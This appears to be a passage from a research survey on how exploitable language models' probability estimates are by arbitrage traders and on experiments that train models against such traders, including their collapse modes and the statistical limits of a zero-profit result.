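When orders jump from buying to selling, there may be no single price at which the trader gains nothing, but a random choice between two close prices can do nearly as well. Suppose a trader buys one share at any price below 0.50 and sells one at 0.50 or above. The predictor tosses a coin and posts either 0.49 or 0.50. On average the trader gains

½ × (w − 0.49) + ½ × (0.50 − w) = 0.005,

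whether the claim is true (w = 1) or false (w = 0). The gain is half the gap between the two prices, so a finer grid makes it as small as the designer likes. The predictor can then face capped traders whose orders flip, and users would hardly notice the difference between 0.49 and 0.50.

Randomness also changes how hard it is to find prices. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) distinguishes two ways of choosing calibrated forecasts. A fixed-point method finds a single forecast each round without randomness, a problem that is essentially in the complexity class PPAD. A minimax method finds a random mixture of forecasts, which is the kind of problem that can be solved in polynomial time. Hazan and Kakade's theorem therefore does not apply to randomised prices.

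Fikioris and colleagues prove that a learner has to randomise in some repeated games. In matching pennies, an opponent that can simulate a predictable learner wins every round and so earns twice what it could by committing to a fixed strategy. They also construct suitable random forecasts in polynomial time. Before each round, the forecaster simulates an opponent that uses gradient ascent to choose probabilities for the outcomes, and the forecaster answers each choice by forecasting those same probabilities. It then draws one of these forecasts at random for the real round. Because the simulated opponent learns to exploit any consistent error and still gains little, no real outcome can add much to the forecaster's accumulated error.

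A trained predictor could similarly post a random price, but the proof applies to forecasts calculated afresh each round, and nobody seems to have tried randomising in a trading game. Randomising also fails for a claim that refers to the price drawn. If a claim is true exactly when its own price is below 0.50, a draw of 0.49 makes it true and the buyer gains 51 cents, while a draw of 0.50 makes it false and the seller gains 50 cents. A designer would have to exclude such claims or make them refer to the probability distribution the price is drawn from.

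## How exploitable are the probabilities that language models give today?

A trader can improve a predictor only if it can find errors in the predictor's prices. Language models are the obvious predictors to start from, because they give a probability for almost any claim written in plain text. Since 2024, several studies have treated these probabilities as prices and calculated what a trader could earn.

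### Fourteen questions about one day

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, though most of the answers came from the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar showed a model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next one. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with cut-off points at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. Taking one, two or three of these ranges at a time gives 14 events. The model answered each question in a separate session, so it could not see its other answers. A linear program then found the highest guaranteed profit per unit staked from betting against the model's answers. They did this for 100 stock-date pairs.

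In one especially inconsistent set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. A trader can buy a third of a share in each smaller range and sell a third of a share in the combined one. The payouts cancel out no matter what the stock does, and the trader keeps a third of the difference, about 0.011.

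The mean profit ranged from 0.002 against GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2. Guaranteed profit is the distance between a model's answers and the nearest coherent ones, so GPT-OSS-120B's answers were on average within about 0.002 of being coherent. Rounding answers to four decimal places can account for at most 0.00005 of this. A forecaster that answered 0.5 to all 14 questions would lose 0.25, not much more than Mistral Small 3.2 did.

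The models' Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar conclude that coherence varies more than accuracy, but stock returns leave little room for accuracy to vary. If returns followed a normal curve, a forecaster that knew only the curve would score about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. The rankings by coherence and by accuracy were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

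### Questions asked apart and together

The trader made more profit when it could bet on linked events. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks jointly, such as whether both would fall sharply, the trader's profit against GPT-OSS-120B rose by 0.0024. Because extra questions can never reduce the best profit, Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Sets that contained all the parts of one event yielded more profit than sets with parts of several events, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

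Adding an irrelevant remark to the questions did more damage. Examples were "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a comment that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven remarks raised the profit, and the worst raised it about tenfold. One of the two most harmful was a user's uninformed gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. If such a remark pulls every answer towards 70%, it can raise the prices of both a claim and its negation, and a trader can profit by selling both.

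Asking all 14 questions at once nearly eliminated the profit, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Averaging five separate answers to each question reduced the profit only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times. The model's errors were therefore mostly stable, which makes them easier for a trader to learn.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities from different conversations often break the laws of probability, while stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation. This may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) calls most models' handling of mutually exclusive and nested outcomes "largely mature", even though other studies keep finding violations. In a training game, the predictor should therefore price linked claims in separate sessions, because the trader may have almost nothing to correct if the whole batch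 is in one prompt.

### Ten consistency checks

Paleka and colleagues, in work first posted in December 2024, measure profit differently. Their trader trades with a logarithmic market maker. When the trader moves a price from p to p′, the market maker pays it ln(p′/p) if the claim is true and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false, where a negative amount is a loss. The score is the largest gain the trader can guarantee.

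Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The trader moves these prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the claim is true, the trader loses 0.106 on the claim and gains 0.117 on its negation. If the claim is false, the trader gains 0.096 on the claim and loses 0.086 on its negation. The profit is about 0.01 either way, and Paleka and colleagues count any score of at least 0.01 as a failed check.

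The logarithmic score is higher for the same shortfall when prices are near 0 or 1. Prices of 0.89 and 0.01 also sum to 0.10 less than 1, so a trader with a capped stake earns 0.05 from either pair. But the logarithmic score for this pair is 0.057, nearly six times the score for the first.

Three of the ten checks compare a claim with its negation, a paraphrase or a consequence. Four concern combinations of claims, such as "A and B" and "A or B". The other three concern conditional probabilities. For example, the probability of A times the probability of B given A should equal the probability of "A and B".

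OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model that is now long out of date, failed more than half of the negation checks and averaged 0.06 across all ten kinds of check. In 2025, the open model Qwen3-8B averaged about half that score on the same checks, even before Chandak and colleagues trained it.

Newer models still make large errors when they answer related questions separately. Yuan and colleagues revised the answers of a GPT-5.1 forecaster. On questions from mid-2026, the sum of its original probabilities for a claim and its negation missed 1 by a root-mean-square average of about 0.22. A trader can earn 0.11 per unit staked on a pair that misses by that much. The error was about 0.28 on questions from prediction markets and 0.13 on questions from economic and other datasets. For sets of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, the root-mean-square error was about 0.47. Squaring gives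 a few very large misses a lot of weight, so the sum for a typical set was probably closer to 1 than these figures suggest.

In Paleka and colleagues' results, the link between consistency and accuracy varied with the consistency check and the set of questions. Across their forecasters, the overall arbitrage score had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.62 for questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 for questions written from news articles. The correlations were much stronger for one check on conditional probabilities, at 0.92 and 0.71. For the negation check they were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that handled negation better tended to be less accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, not far below those for the overall arbitrage score. Much of the link may arise because stronger models do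 better on most tests.

### Two ways to read a price

A researcher can get a probability from a language model by asking it to write a number or by looking at the probability it assigns to "yes" as the next word. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared the two methods on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, whose probabilities should sum to 1. Qwen3.8-27B's sums differed from 1 by an average of 0.122 with written numbers and 0.293 with next-word probabilities.

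The two methods also erred in opposite directions. The written numbers for a statement and its negation added up to slightly more than 1 on average, while the next-word probabilities added up to about 0.74. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the next-word method rejected both. A trader that had learned to buy both sides at the next-word prices would usually lose money doing the same at the written ones. The designer of a training game therefore has to choose one way of reading prices, and training might not correct the errors in the other.

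Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. Its totals were off by only 0.064, but that is still about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. So a system built to output probabilities can be much less exploitable than a general language model, though still not coherent.

### Low exploitability from certainty

Before training anything, Dragonevskiy registered a rule that the project would end if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for every model tested. The test used 600 groups of linked claims about real facts, such as capitals and the heights of mountains, and about invented people and objects. The median was below 0.05 for all four models, which had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

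Dragonevskiy accepted the conclusion for that measure but then looked at where the remaining profit came from. The table gives profits per unit staked. In the "across formats" columns, the trader buys a claim in the format where it is cheaper and sells the same claim in the other. One format is a yes-or-no question in Russian, and the other is a true-or-false question in English.

| Model | Median, main test | Median on negations, Russian / English | Mean across formats | Claims earning over 0.25 across formats |
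|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.472 / 0.165 | 0.151 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.177 / 0.001 | 0.021 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.038 / 0.105 | 0.064 | 13% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.052 / 0.117 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

The main test combined four kinds of link, and a useless predictor can pass three of them. Suppose a model answers "yes" to everything with certainty. It gives two paraphrases the same price. It prices A, B and "A and B" all at 1, which is coherent, and its prices for a chain of comparisons are coherent too. It fails only on negation, because it prices both a claim and its negation at 1. A trader then earns 0.5, the most that any pair can yield. A median over all four kinds can hide this failure completely.

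The profits across formats are a better reason to continue, but Dragonevskiy found them after the registered test had failed. The formats also differ in both wording and language, so some of the profit may come from the models' weaker Russian. Dragonevskiy discarded the first run because one answer option began with the same Cyrillic letter as the Russian word for "true", which caused the reading method to invert some answers.

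A later check made the low medians less impressive. Dragonevskiy scored each answer's confidence from 0 for a probability of 0.5 to 1 for complete certainty. The 7B model scored close to 1 almost everywhere. Even its 10th-percentile score was at least 0.70 for every kind of link, which corresponds to a probability above about 0.95 or below about 0.05. The model was about as certain of claims about invented things, which it had no basis for judging, as it was of real facts. Some of its apparent coherence was therefore like that of the model that always says "yes".

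When the 7B model gave contradictory answers with certainty, they were highly exploitable. On negations and paraphrases, the median profit was 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths, close to the maximum of 0.5, but zero for capitals and people's ages. The pattern may not be general, since SmolLM3-3B was much more confident about real facts than about invented ones, as a predictor should be.

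Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found the same problem with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They asked it questions that take two steps to answer and compared its confidence in the whole answer with its confidence in the second step when given the first. The second step alone is easier, so confidence in it should be at least as high. When the model stated its confidence as a number, it broke this rule only 4.9% of the time, mainly because nearly all its numbers were close to 1. When they instead measured confidence by asking each question 16 times and checking how often the answers agreed, the model broke the rule 31% of the time.

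### Claims that nobody has proved

Nearly all these tests use forecasts or simple facts, not unproved mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on open mathematics. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and stated a probability for each. An audit found that 87 were clear and still open. The model then worked on those 87 for about three weeks.

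The model's average probability that it would settle a conjecture was 0.617, but it settled only 9 of the 87, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 0.5 every time. A trader who sold one share of each claim at the model's probability would have made about 51 cents per share. The probabilities were more useful for ranking the conjectures, since one that the model settled had a higher probability than one it didn't about 71% of the time.

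These shares pay only if the model finds a proof or counterexample before a deadline, so the prices are weak evidence of whether the conjectures are true. The model also chose the problems. Choosing those with the highest estimates tends to favor overestimates, so its probabilities for a random list might be less inflated. The profit is calculated by comparing prices with outcomes. Khaitan and colleagues did not ask for prices on negations or consequences, so nobody can calculate a profit that is guaranteed whatever the outcomes.

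Two other projects include mathematical claims but not the probabilities that models assign to them. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) ran language models on 492 open conjectures about number sequences, all written in Lean, and the models settled 147. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent papers. Models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, and 84% of these passed a review by another copy of the model. Some counterexamples only exploited an intended condition that was missing from the conjecture's statement.

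A researcher could test both coherence and accuracy on unproved mathematics by asking a model to assign probabilities to each of these conjectures, its negation and a few of its consequences before any attempt to settle the conjecture. No published test of this kind appears to exist.

### Prices over time

The logical induction criterion applies to a whole sequence of prices, while most of these studies record prices at one moment. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) is an exception. It tracks a model's probabilities as the model reads more of its own output, and tests whether they drift in a predictable direction, which a trader could exploit.

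Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, studied simulated groups of language models, each revising its probability after seeing its neighbours' probabilities. They asked Qwen3-4B for each revision twice, once for a claim and once for its opposite, with every number in the question reversed to match. The two answers added up to 1.18 on average.

They then ran pairs of groups for several rounds with three small models. One group discussed the claim and the other its opposite, starting from probabilities that summed to one. Consistent revisions would have preserved that sum, but after five rounds it no longer held for any of the three models. Averaging each probability with one minus its partner's made the probabilities consistent in every round. By the last round, though, the averages were more accurate than the better of the two original wordings for only one model.

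## What happened when language models were trained against a trader?

Dragonevskiy trained language models against a trader in four experiments in 2026. These appear to be the only published experiments of this kind. Before each one, Dragonevskiy wrote the criteria for success in a dated file. The files stayed in the project's own directory until the paper came out, so the only evidence for their dates is the author's own records.

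### Training against an exact formula

The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, for 1,000 steps. The control runs used only a task loss, which rewarded correct yes-or-no answers about real facts. The other runs used the same batches but added the trader's profit to the loss at full weight (λ = 1). This trader was a pair of formulas for the best guaranteed profit, rather than a network. One formula applied to a claim and its negation, and the other to the same claim in the Russian and English formats.

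Each version ran four times with different random seeds. The table gives averages over these runs for claims that did not appear in training. Profits are per unit staked. The reasoning questions give a chain of comparisons, such as "A is higher than B" and "B is higher than C", and ask what follows.

| | Untrained model | Control | With the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
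| Mean profit across formats | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 86.2% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy on reasoning questions | 72.0% | 95.0% | 70.4% |

The criteria required the trader's profit to be lower than in the control by a factor of at least three on negations and at least two across formats, and accuracy to be maintained. The profit on negations fell more than a hundredfold, easily meeting its criterion. The profit across formats fell by a factor of 2.2, but the runs varied so much that the result failed the criterion. Accuracy on facts was 7.3 percentage points below the control, so it failed too.

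Learning facts can make a model less consistent. In the control runs, accuracy rose by 31 points, but the trader's profit on negations also rose. Chandak and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions.

The averages combine runs with very different results. In one run, the profit on negations fell to 0.006 while the model answered 85.5% of the fact questions and 97.5% of the reasoning questions correctly, about as well as the control. In two others, accuracy on the reasoning questions fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, one in which the model priced everything near 0.5 and another in which it gave extreme prices that were consistent with each other but had little relation to the truth.

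### Why empty answers cost nothing

Both kinds of collapse leave the trader with no profit. For a case where a claim is true, the table shows the trader's profit at several pairs of prices, and the loss from an anchor equal to half the squared error on each claim.

| Price of the claim | Price of its negation | Trader's profit | Anchor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
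| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The trader makes the same profit whether the predictor's two prices are correct, uninformative (0.5 and 0.5) or the exact opposite of the truth. It makes more when the prices are 0.9 and 0.5, although these are more accurate than 0.5 and 0.5. A predictor trained only to minimize its losses to the trader therefore does better by setting both prices to 0.5 than by leaving them inconsistent, even though this discards information about the claim.

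Extreme wrong prices persist because replacing every price p with 1 − p changes neither the profit on any negation nor the profit across formats. Training on these two profits therefore doesn't favor a well-informed model over one that gets everything backwards.

The task loss rewarded the truth, but it may have helped push some runs towards 0.5 at the start. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. A model that prices every claim at 0.89 or 0.11 and is right 55% of the time has an average loss of about 1.06. Pricing everything at 0.5 cuts this to 0.69 and also removes the trader's profit. To reduce the loss further, the model has to learn the facts, which takes longer.

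A reward for agreement can produce a similar collapse without a trader. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model whenever its answer to a mathematics problem matched the most common of its 32 answers. On a set of about 17,400 problems, the model at first improved about as fast as one trained on the correct answers. Its accuracy on other tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply just as its reward jumped. By the end, it wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Giving the same answer every time earns the highest possible reward because all 32 answers then match.

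Encouraging varied answers can prevent this collapse, but it doesn't lead the model to the correct answer. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analysed a model that chooses among several answers to one problem. Training rewards the model for agreeing with itself, while a second term of strength c pulls all the answers towards equal probability. With ten possible answers, the model ends up favouring a single answer if c is below 0.10 and gives all ten the same probability if c is above about 0.28. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

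If c is below 0.10, the answer that was most likely at the start almost always wins. Because the added term treats all answers alike, it can't change their order, so it can't correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang also tested a bonus for rare answers on 500 mathematics problems. The bonus prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right, but it lowered the chance that a single answer was right.

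Unlike such a bonus, an anchor favours true answers over false ones. The trader earns nothing on three of the pairs in the table of prices, and only the anchor distinguishes between them.

### Adding an anchor

The second experiment added this anchor for every claim in the trader's pairs that was known to be true or false. It pulled the price of a true claim towards 1 in both formats and the price of its negation towards 0. Claims about invented people and objects had no anchor, since 0.5 is a reasonable price for them.

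Dragonevskiy also reduced the weight on the trader's profit from 1 to 0.3 in the main runs. Another change, which applied to every run including the controls, was to keep the version with the lowest sum of the trader's two profits and the error rate on a separate set of facts.

| | Untrained model | Control (10 runs) | Anchor and trader, λ = 0.3 (10 runs) | Anchor and trader, λ = 1 (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
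| Median profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 | 0.0003 |
| Mean profit across formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 | 0.058 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy on reasoning questions | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% | 95.1% |

The experiment met every criterion. In the main runs, profit on negations was nearly 200 times lower than in the control, and profit across formats was 2.8 times lower. The differences in accuracy were small compared with the variation between runs. The criteria required at least eight of the ten runs to be stable, and exactly eight were. One of the other two did degrade, while the other answered 84% of the reasoning questions correctly, just short of the required 85%.

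The trader's profit of 0.041 across formats means that the two prices of a claim still differed by about 0.08 on average. Increasing the weight on this profit from λ = 0.3 to λ = 1 didn't reduce the gap. The average profit was higher at λ = 1, though only four runs used that weight.

Dragonevskiy credits the anchor with stabilizing training at λ = 1, where half of the earlier runs had collapsed. The anchor probably helped, but the earlier runs also kept their final version, while the later runs kept their best. Keeping the best version would have rescued any run that was good for a while and then collapsed, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the anchor from the effect of choosing the best version.

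The score used to choose versions may also have been a poor guide. It fell from 1.03 to 0.003 within 600 steps. Since the score includes the error rate on a set of facts, the model must have answered at least 99.7% of that set correctly, compared with about 85% of the test facts. The set was therefore probably much easier than the test facts, or much closer to the training facts.

### Groups of three claims

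The trader only bet on pairs of claims, but training against it also made the models more consistent on chains of comparisons, which need three. Dragonevskiy had predicted that the consistency wouldn't extend to patterns that need three claims. The mean profit on such a chain was 0.0036 for the untrained model, 0.020 for the control and 0.0015 for the main runs with an anchor, all ten of which had a lower profit than the control. The improvement may have carried over because these chains use the same relations as the pairs, such as "higher than". The improvement over the untrained model was small in absolute terms because a trader could already earn very little from that model on chains.

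The result for "A and B" is less clear. In the first experiment, the mean profit on this pattern was 0.070 for the untrained model, 0.118 for the control and 0.069 for the model trained against the trader. Dragonevskiy interprets this as no change beyond noise, as predicted. That is right relative to the untrained model, but compared with the control, training on pairs seems to have prevented some damage here too.

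### A trader that learned where to bet

The third experiment again used the 1.5-billion-parameter model but replaced the formulas with a small network. The network learned to divide its stake among eight portfolios, four with real links and four worthless decoys, with no indication of which were which.

Over four runs, the trader came to put an average of 75% of its stake on the real links, up from about 50% at the start. The predictor that trained against it met all the criteria:

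- the profit on negations fell to 0.000, when the limit was 0.01;
- the profit across formats fell to 0.041, when the limit was 0.06;
- accuracy on facts was 83.6%.

On these measures, training against the learned trader worked as well as training with the exact formulas. But accuracy on the reasoning questions, which the criteria didn't cover, varied widely between runs and averaged only 73.5%. This average was about 18 points below that of the runs with exact formulas, and no better than the untrained model's accuracy. Dragonevskiy suggests that training two networks against each other adds instability of its own, as the theory of such games would suggest.

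The trader only chose among ready-made portfolios. Unlike the traders in the logical induction criterion, it didn't have to decide which claims to combine or how many shares of each to buy. The surface features it was given, such as shared words, may have made even choosing a portfolio easy. A claim and its negation share nearly all their words, while a decoy pairs a claim with the negation of an unrelated one.

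The experiment also doesn't show that the trader's learning helped the predictor, because Dragonevskiy doesn't report a comparison with a trader that never learned. If such a trader always divided its stake equally, half would still be on real links, and the decoys would add nothing to the predictor's loss. The pressure on the predictor to correct inconsistent prices would be about two-thirds as strong as with a trader that put 75% on real links, and that might have been enough.

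The trader also gains less from improving as the predictor gets better. A perfect trader would stake nothing on the decoys, but once the real links earn only 0.001 per unit staked, moving the last quarter of the stake from the decoys to the real links gains just 0.00025. This may partly explain why the trader stopped well short of putting 100% of its stake on the real links.

### Was it the trader or the anchor?

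The anchor pushes a claim and its negation towards opposite prices, so it might have produced much of the improvement without the trader. A fourth experiment tested this by repeating the main runs with the anchor but no trader.

| | Control | Anchor only | Anchor and trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit across formats | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

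On negations, the anchor alone cut the profit by a factor of 2.4, and the trader cut it by a further factor of about 80. Across formats, the anchor alone didn't reduce the profit, even though it pulled both prices of each training claim towards the same true answer. This is probably because the test used new facts, many of which the model didn't know, and training on known answers can make a model more confident without making it give the same guess in both formats.

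This is the best evidence in the four experiments that comparing related prices teaches the models something that training on known answers doesn't. But the opponent in these runs was again a pair of formulas, so the comparison supports penalizing inconsistent prices without showing whether an opponent that learns adds anything.

Dragonevskiy also corrected the untrained model's prices by moving each pair of prices to the nearest consistent pair. This raised accuracy on pairs of a claim and its negation from 52.7% to 61.2%, but lowered accuracy on claims asked in two formats from 50.0% to 46.8%.

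Accuracy can fall even though, by the theorem, such a correction always lowers the total Brier loss, because accuracy only measures whether a price is on the right side of 0.5. Suppose a true claim has a price of 0.55 in one format and 0.15 in the other. The correction sets both to 0.35. The total Brier loss falls from 0.925 to 0.845, but the number of correct answers falls from one to none.

### Another model and another wording

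To see whether the results depended on the Qwen models, Dragonevskiy repeated the training on Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, an open model with 3.8 billion parameters, using six runs with the exact trader and the anchor and six controls. The profit across formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061, just enough to meet the criterion of a twofold reduction. Accuracy on facts was 82.2%, compared with 77.6% for the control. Five of the six runs were stable.

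On negations, the median profit fell from 0.086 to less than 0.0001, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. A trader can earn at most 0.5 per unit staked on such a pair, so a mean of 0.076 implies that at least 15% of the pairs remained exploitable. A trader that could pick out those pairs would still do well. The figures for negations in the first two Qwen experiments are also medians, so a similar minority of pairs could have remained exploitable there.

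A model might also learn to handle one phrase without learning what negation means. All the Russian training pairs expressed negation with a phrase meaning "it is not the case that", so Dragonevskiy tested the trained Phi models with a different phrase, meaning "it is false that". The median profit with the new phrase was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for the control, so most of the improvement carried over. With the familiar phrase, the profit was below 0.00001, so some of what the models had learned depended on the wording.

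The main Qwen runs could not be tested this way because their trained weights no longer existed. The Qwen runs with only an anchor did almost equally well with both phrases, at profits of 0.118 and 0.128. But even with the familiar phrase, their prices were still far from consistent, so they had much less consistency to lose.

### Failures at 7 billion parameters

Training was less reliable on a larger model. In the third experiment, Dragonevskiy applied the exact trader and the anchor to Qwen2.5-7B, with the settings that had worked on the small model. The profit on negations fell from 0.118 to 0.000, which met the criterion. The profit across formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, a factor of 1.9, which missed the required factor of 2.

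The experiment also failed to meet the criteria for accuracy and stability. One of the four runs collapsed, with 51.3% accuracy on the fact questions, and another narrowly missed the stability standard. The other two answered about 80% of the fact questions and nearly all the reasoning questions correctly. Two of the four control runs also had problems, as their best-scoring version was the untrained model.

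The larger model may have been harder to train because it was nearly certain about most answers. A language model computes its probabilities with a function that flattens out near 0 and 1, so a gradient step moves a nearly certain price very little. For the same error, the trader's profit and the Brier anchor each give the model a gradient about 25 times smaller at a price of 0.99 than at 0.50.

Dragonevskiy later tried two other settings, halving the weight on the trader's profit to 0.15 or raising the weight on the anchor from 0.5 to 0.8. None of the four runs, two per setting, collapsed. Their accuracy was 76% to 80% on facts and at least 98% on reasoning questions. This suggests the method needs new settings for each size of model. Four runs are too few to establish how often training would succeed, and Dragonevskiy set no criteria for them in advance.

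### What the experiments left out

All the training and test claims came from the same families of templates, apart from the new phrase for negation. Nobody has tested whether the improvement extends to ordinary text. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

Dragonevskiy also read every price from the probability of the first word of the answer. Reading prices this way failed three times during the project. Each time, the usual filter missed the fault, and implausibly large profits across formats revealed it. Dragonevskiy didn't check whether training had improved the probabilities that the models write as numbers.

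The trader class was also very small, because every portfolio in training combined only two prices. Dragonevskiy's plan to move on to groups of three or more is untested. Andrews suggests widening the search differently, by having a second model propose new sets of questions based on where earlier penalties were high, but has not tried this.

The experiments left out several central parts of the logical induction criterion. They had no deductive process, so they couldn't test whether a predictor learns to recognise theorems before their proofs appear.

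There was no trading over time either, because each batch settled at once. The closest experiment on price movements, *From Drift to Coherence*, had no trader. When its models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, their probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. After further training, the models started closer to the probabilities they would later reach.

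After Llama-3.1-8B was trained against a trader, its accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original model's on three sets of questions. The effect on calibration depended on the prompt. When the prompt included five of the model's own sampled answers, the trained model's calibration error was lower than the original's on all three sets. With only one sampled answer, it was lower on one set and higher on the other two. The models received no new information about the question between answers, so the experiment tested whether they could predict their own drift, not how they respond to proofs.

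No experiment trained a predictor against a trader on unproved mathematics. Dragonevskiy's claims about invented objects are the nearest equivalent to open conjectures, because the predictor had no answers to learn from. But these claims have no true answers, so they can test whether prices are consistent but not whether they are accurate. A conjecture that a prover settles after training could test both.

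## What does it show when a trained trader cannot make money?

If a trader makes money on fresh claims, the predictor is exploitable by at least that much, apart from sampling error. A trader trained by gradient steps may miss a profit, so its failure to make money is weaker evidence that the predictor is not exploitable. Most of Dragonevskiy's experiments avoided this problem within each pair of claims by using an exact formula for the best trader's profit.

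The claims have to be fresh because a tester who tries many traders will find some that profit by luck. Suppose 1,000 traders each buy or sell, at random, one share of each of 1,000 claims priced at 50 cents. The luckiest trader will earn about 5 cents per claim on these claims, but nothing on average on new ones.

### Four readings of a zero result

A tester who sees a profit of zero might draw any of four conclusions.

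| Conclusion | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| This trader made nothing on this sample | gains on some claims may cancel losses on others |
| This trader would make nothing on new claims from the same source | the sample may be unlucky, or too small to include rare errors |
| No trader in its class would make money | training may have missed a profitable trader |
| No efficient trader would make money | the class may leave out the traders that matter |

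Even on the sample, an average profit of zero can be misleading. Suppose a trader gains 9 cents per claim on geometry, which makes up a tenth of the sample, and loses 1 cent per claim on everything else. Its average profit is zero, but a trader that made only the geometry bets would do well. A tester can check for this by calculating the profit for each type of claim, although with enough types, some will show a profit by luck.

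The conclusion about all efficient traders would still fall short of the logical induction criterion, which concerns total gains over an infinite run.

### What a sample can rule out

Suppose a tester chooses a trader and then draws 10,000 independent claims, on each of which the trader's profit must lie between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the trader's true average profit is, with 95% confidence, at most

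observed average + 2 × √(ln 20 / (2 × 10,000)) = observed average + 0.024.

If the observed average profit is zero, the trader could still be earning up to 2.4 cents per claim, or $24,000 over a million claims. Halving this limit takes four times as many independent claims.

The limit applies only to the trader that the tester chose. If a tester picks a million traders in advance and none of them makes money on the 10,000 claims, ln 20 becomes ln 20,000,000, and the limit that covers all of them is 0.058. To bring the limit back to 0.024 for every network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, the tester would need about 37 million claims. Nobody could run every such network on that many claims, so a tester has to search for the best trader, and any conclusion about the class depends on how good the search is.

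Random samples are also bad at finding rare errors, as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out. Suppose a predictor is wrong on one claim in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 claims misses every error with probability 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. The sample needs about 30,000 claims to have a 95% chance of including even one error, and a trader usually needs many examples to learn a pattern.

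Even a trader that recognised all these errors and earned 90 cents on each would average only 0.00009 over all claims, far below the limit of 0.024. So the test can't distinguish this predictor from a perfect one.

### Patterns that gradient training misses

A network may be able to represent a profitable strategy that gradient training never finds. The standard example is parity, whether a count is odd or even. Suppose each claim has 30 yes-or-no features and is true exactly when an odd number of features in some fixed subset are "yes". If the predictor prices all the claims at 0.50, a trader that knows the subset earns 50 cents per share.

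*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) describes an experiment on this problem in which a network large enough to represent every possible parity did no better than guessing with about 30 features after a reasonable training time. The difficulty lies in the training method, since Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve a set of linear equations, can find the subset from a few dozen solved examples.

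Gradients fail here because a small change to one weight alters the trader's orders on many claims at once. Changing any one feature in the subset flips the answer, so those claims are split almost evenly between true and false. The gains and losses nearly cancel, and the gradient is too small to guide the next step.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved this for networks with one layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, trained by gradient descent with random noise added at each step. The quantity they trained the network to maximize is exactly twice a trader's average profit when every price is 0.50. A network with one more unit than the number of features in the subset can represent the parity perfectly. Yet unless the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the subset, training almost certainly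 leaves the average profit exponentially close to zero. Because the constants in the proof are loose, the theorem gives a meaningful bound only for subsets of hundreds of features, but the earlier experiment failed with about 30.

Training for longer can help when the subset is small. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) reports that several kinds of network learn parities of a few features among many. The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly, although the weights improve throughout. The number of steps grows roughly as a power of the total number of features, and the exponent rises with the size of the subset. If the exponent equalled the size of the subset, three features among 50 would take about 125,000 steps, and six would take about 16 billion. A flat profit curve may therefore mean only that the tester stopped too early.

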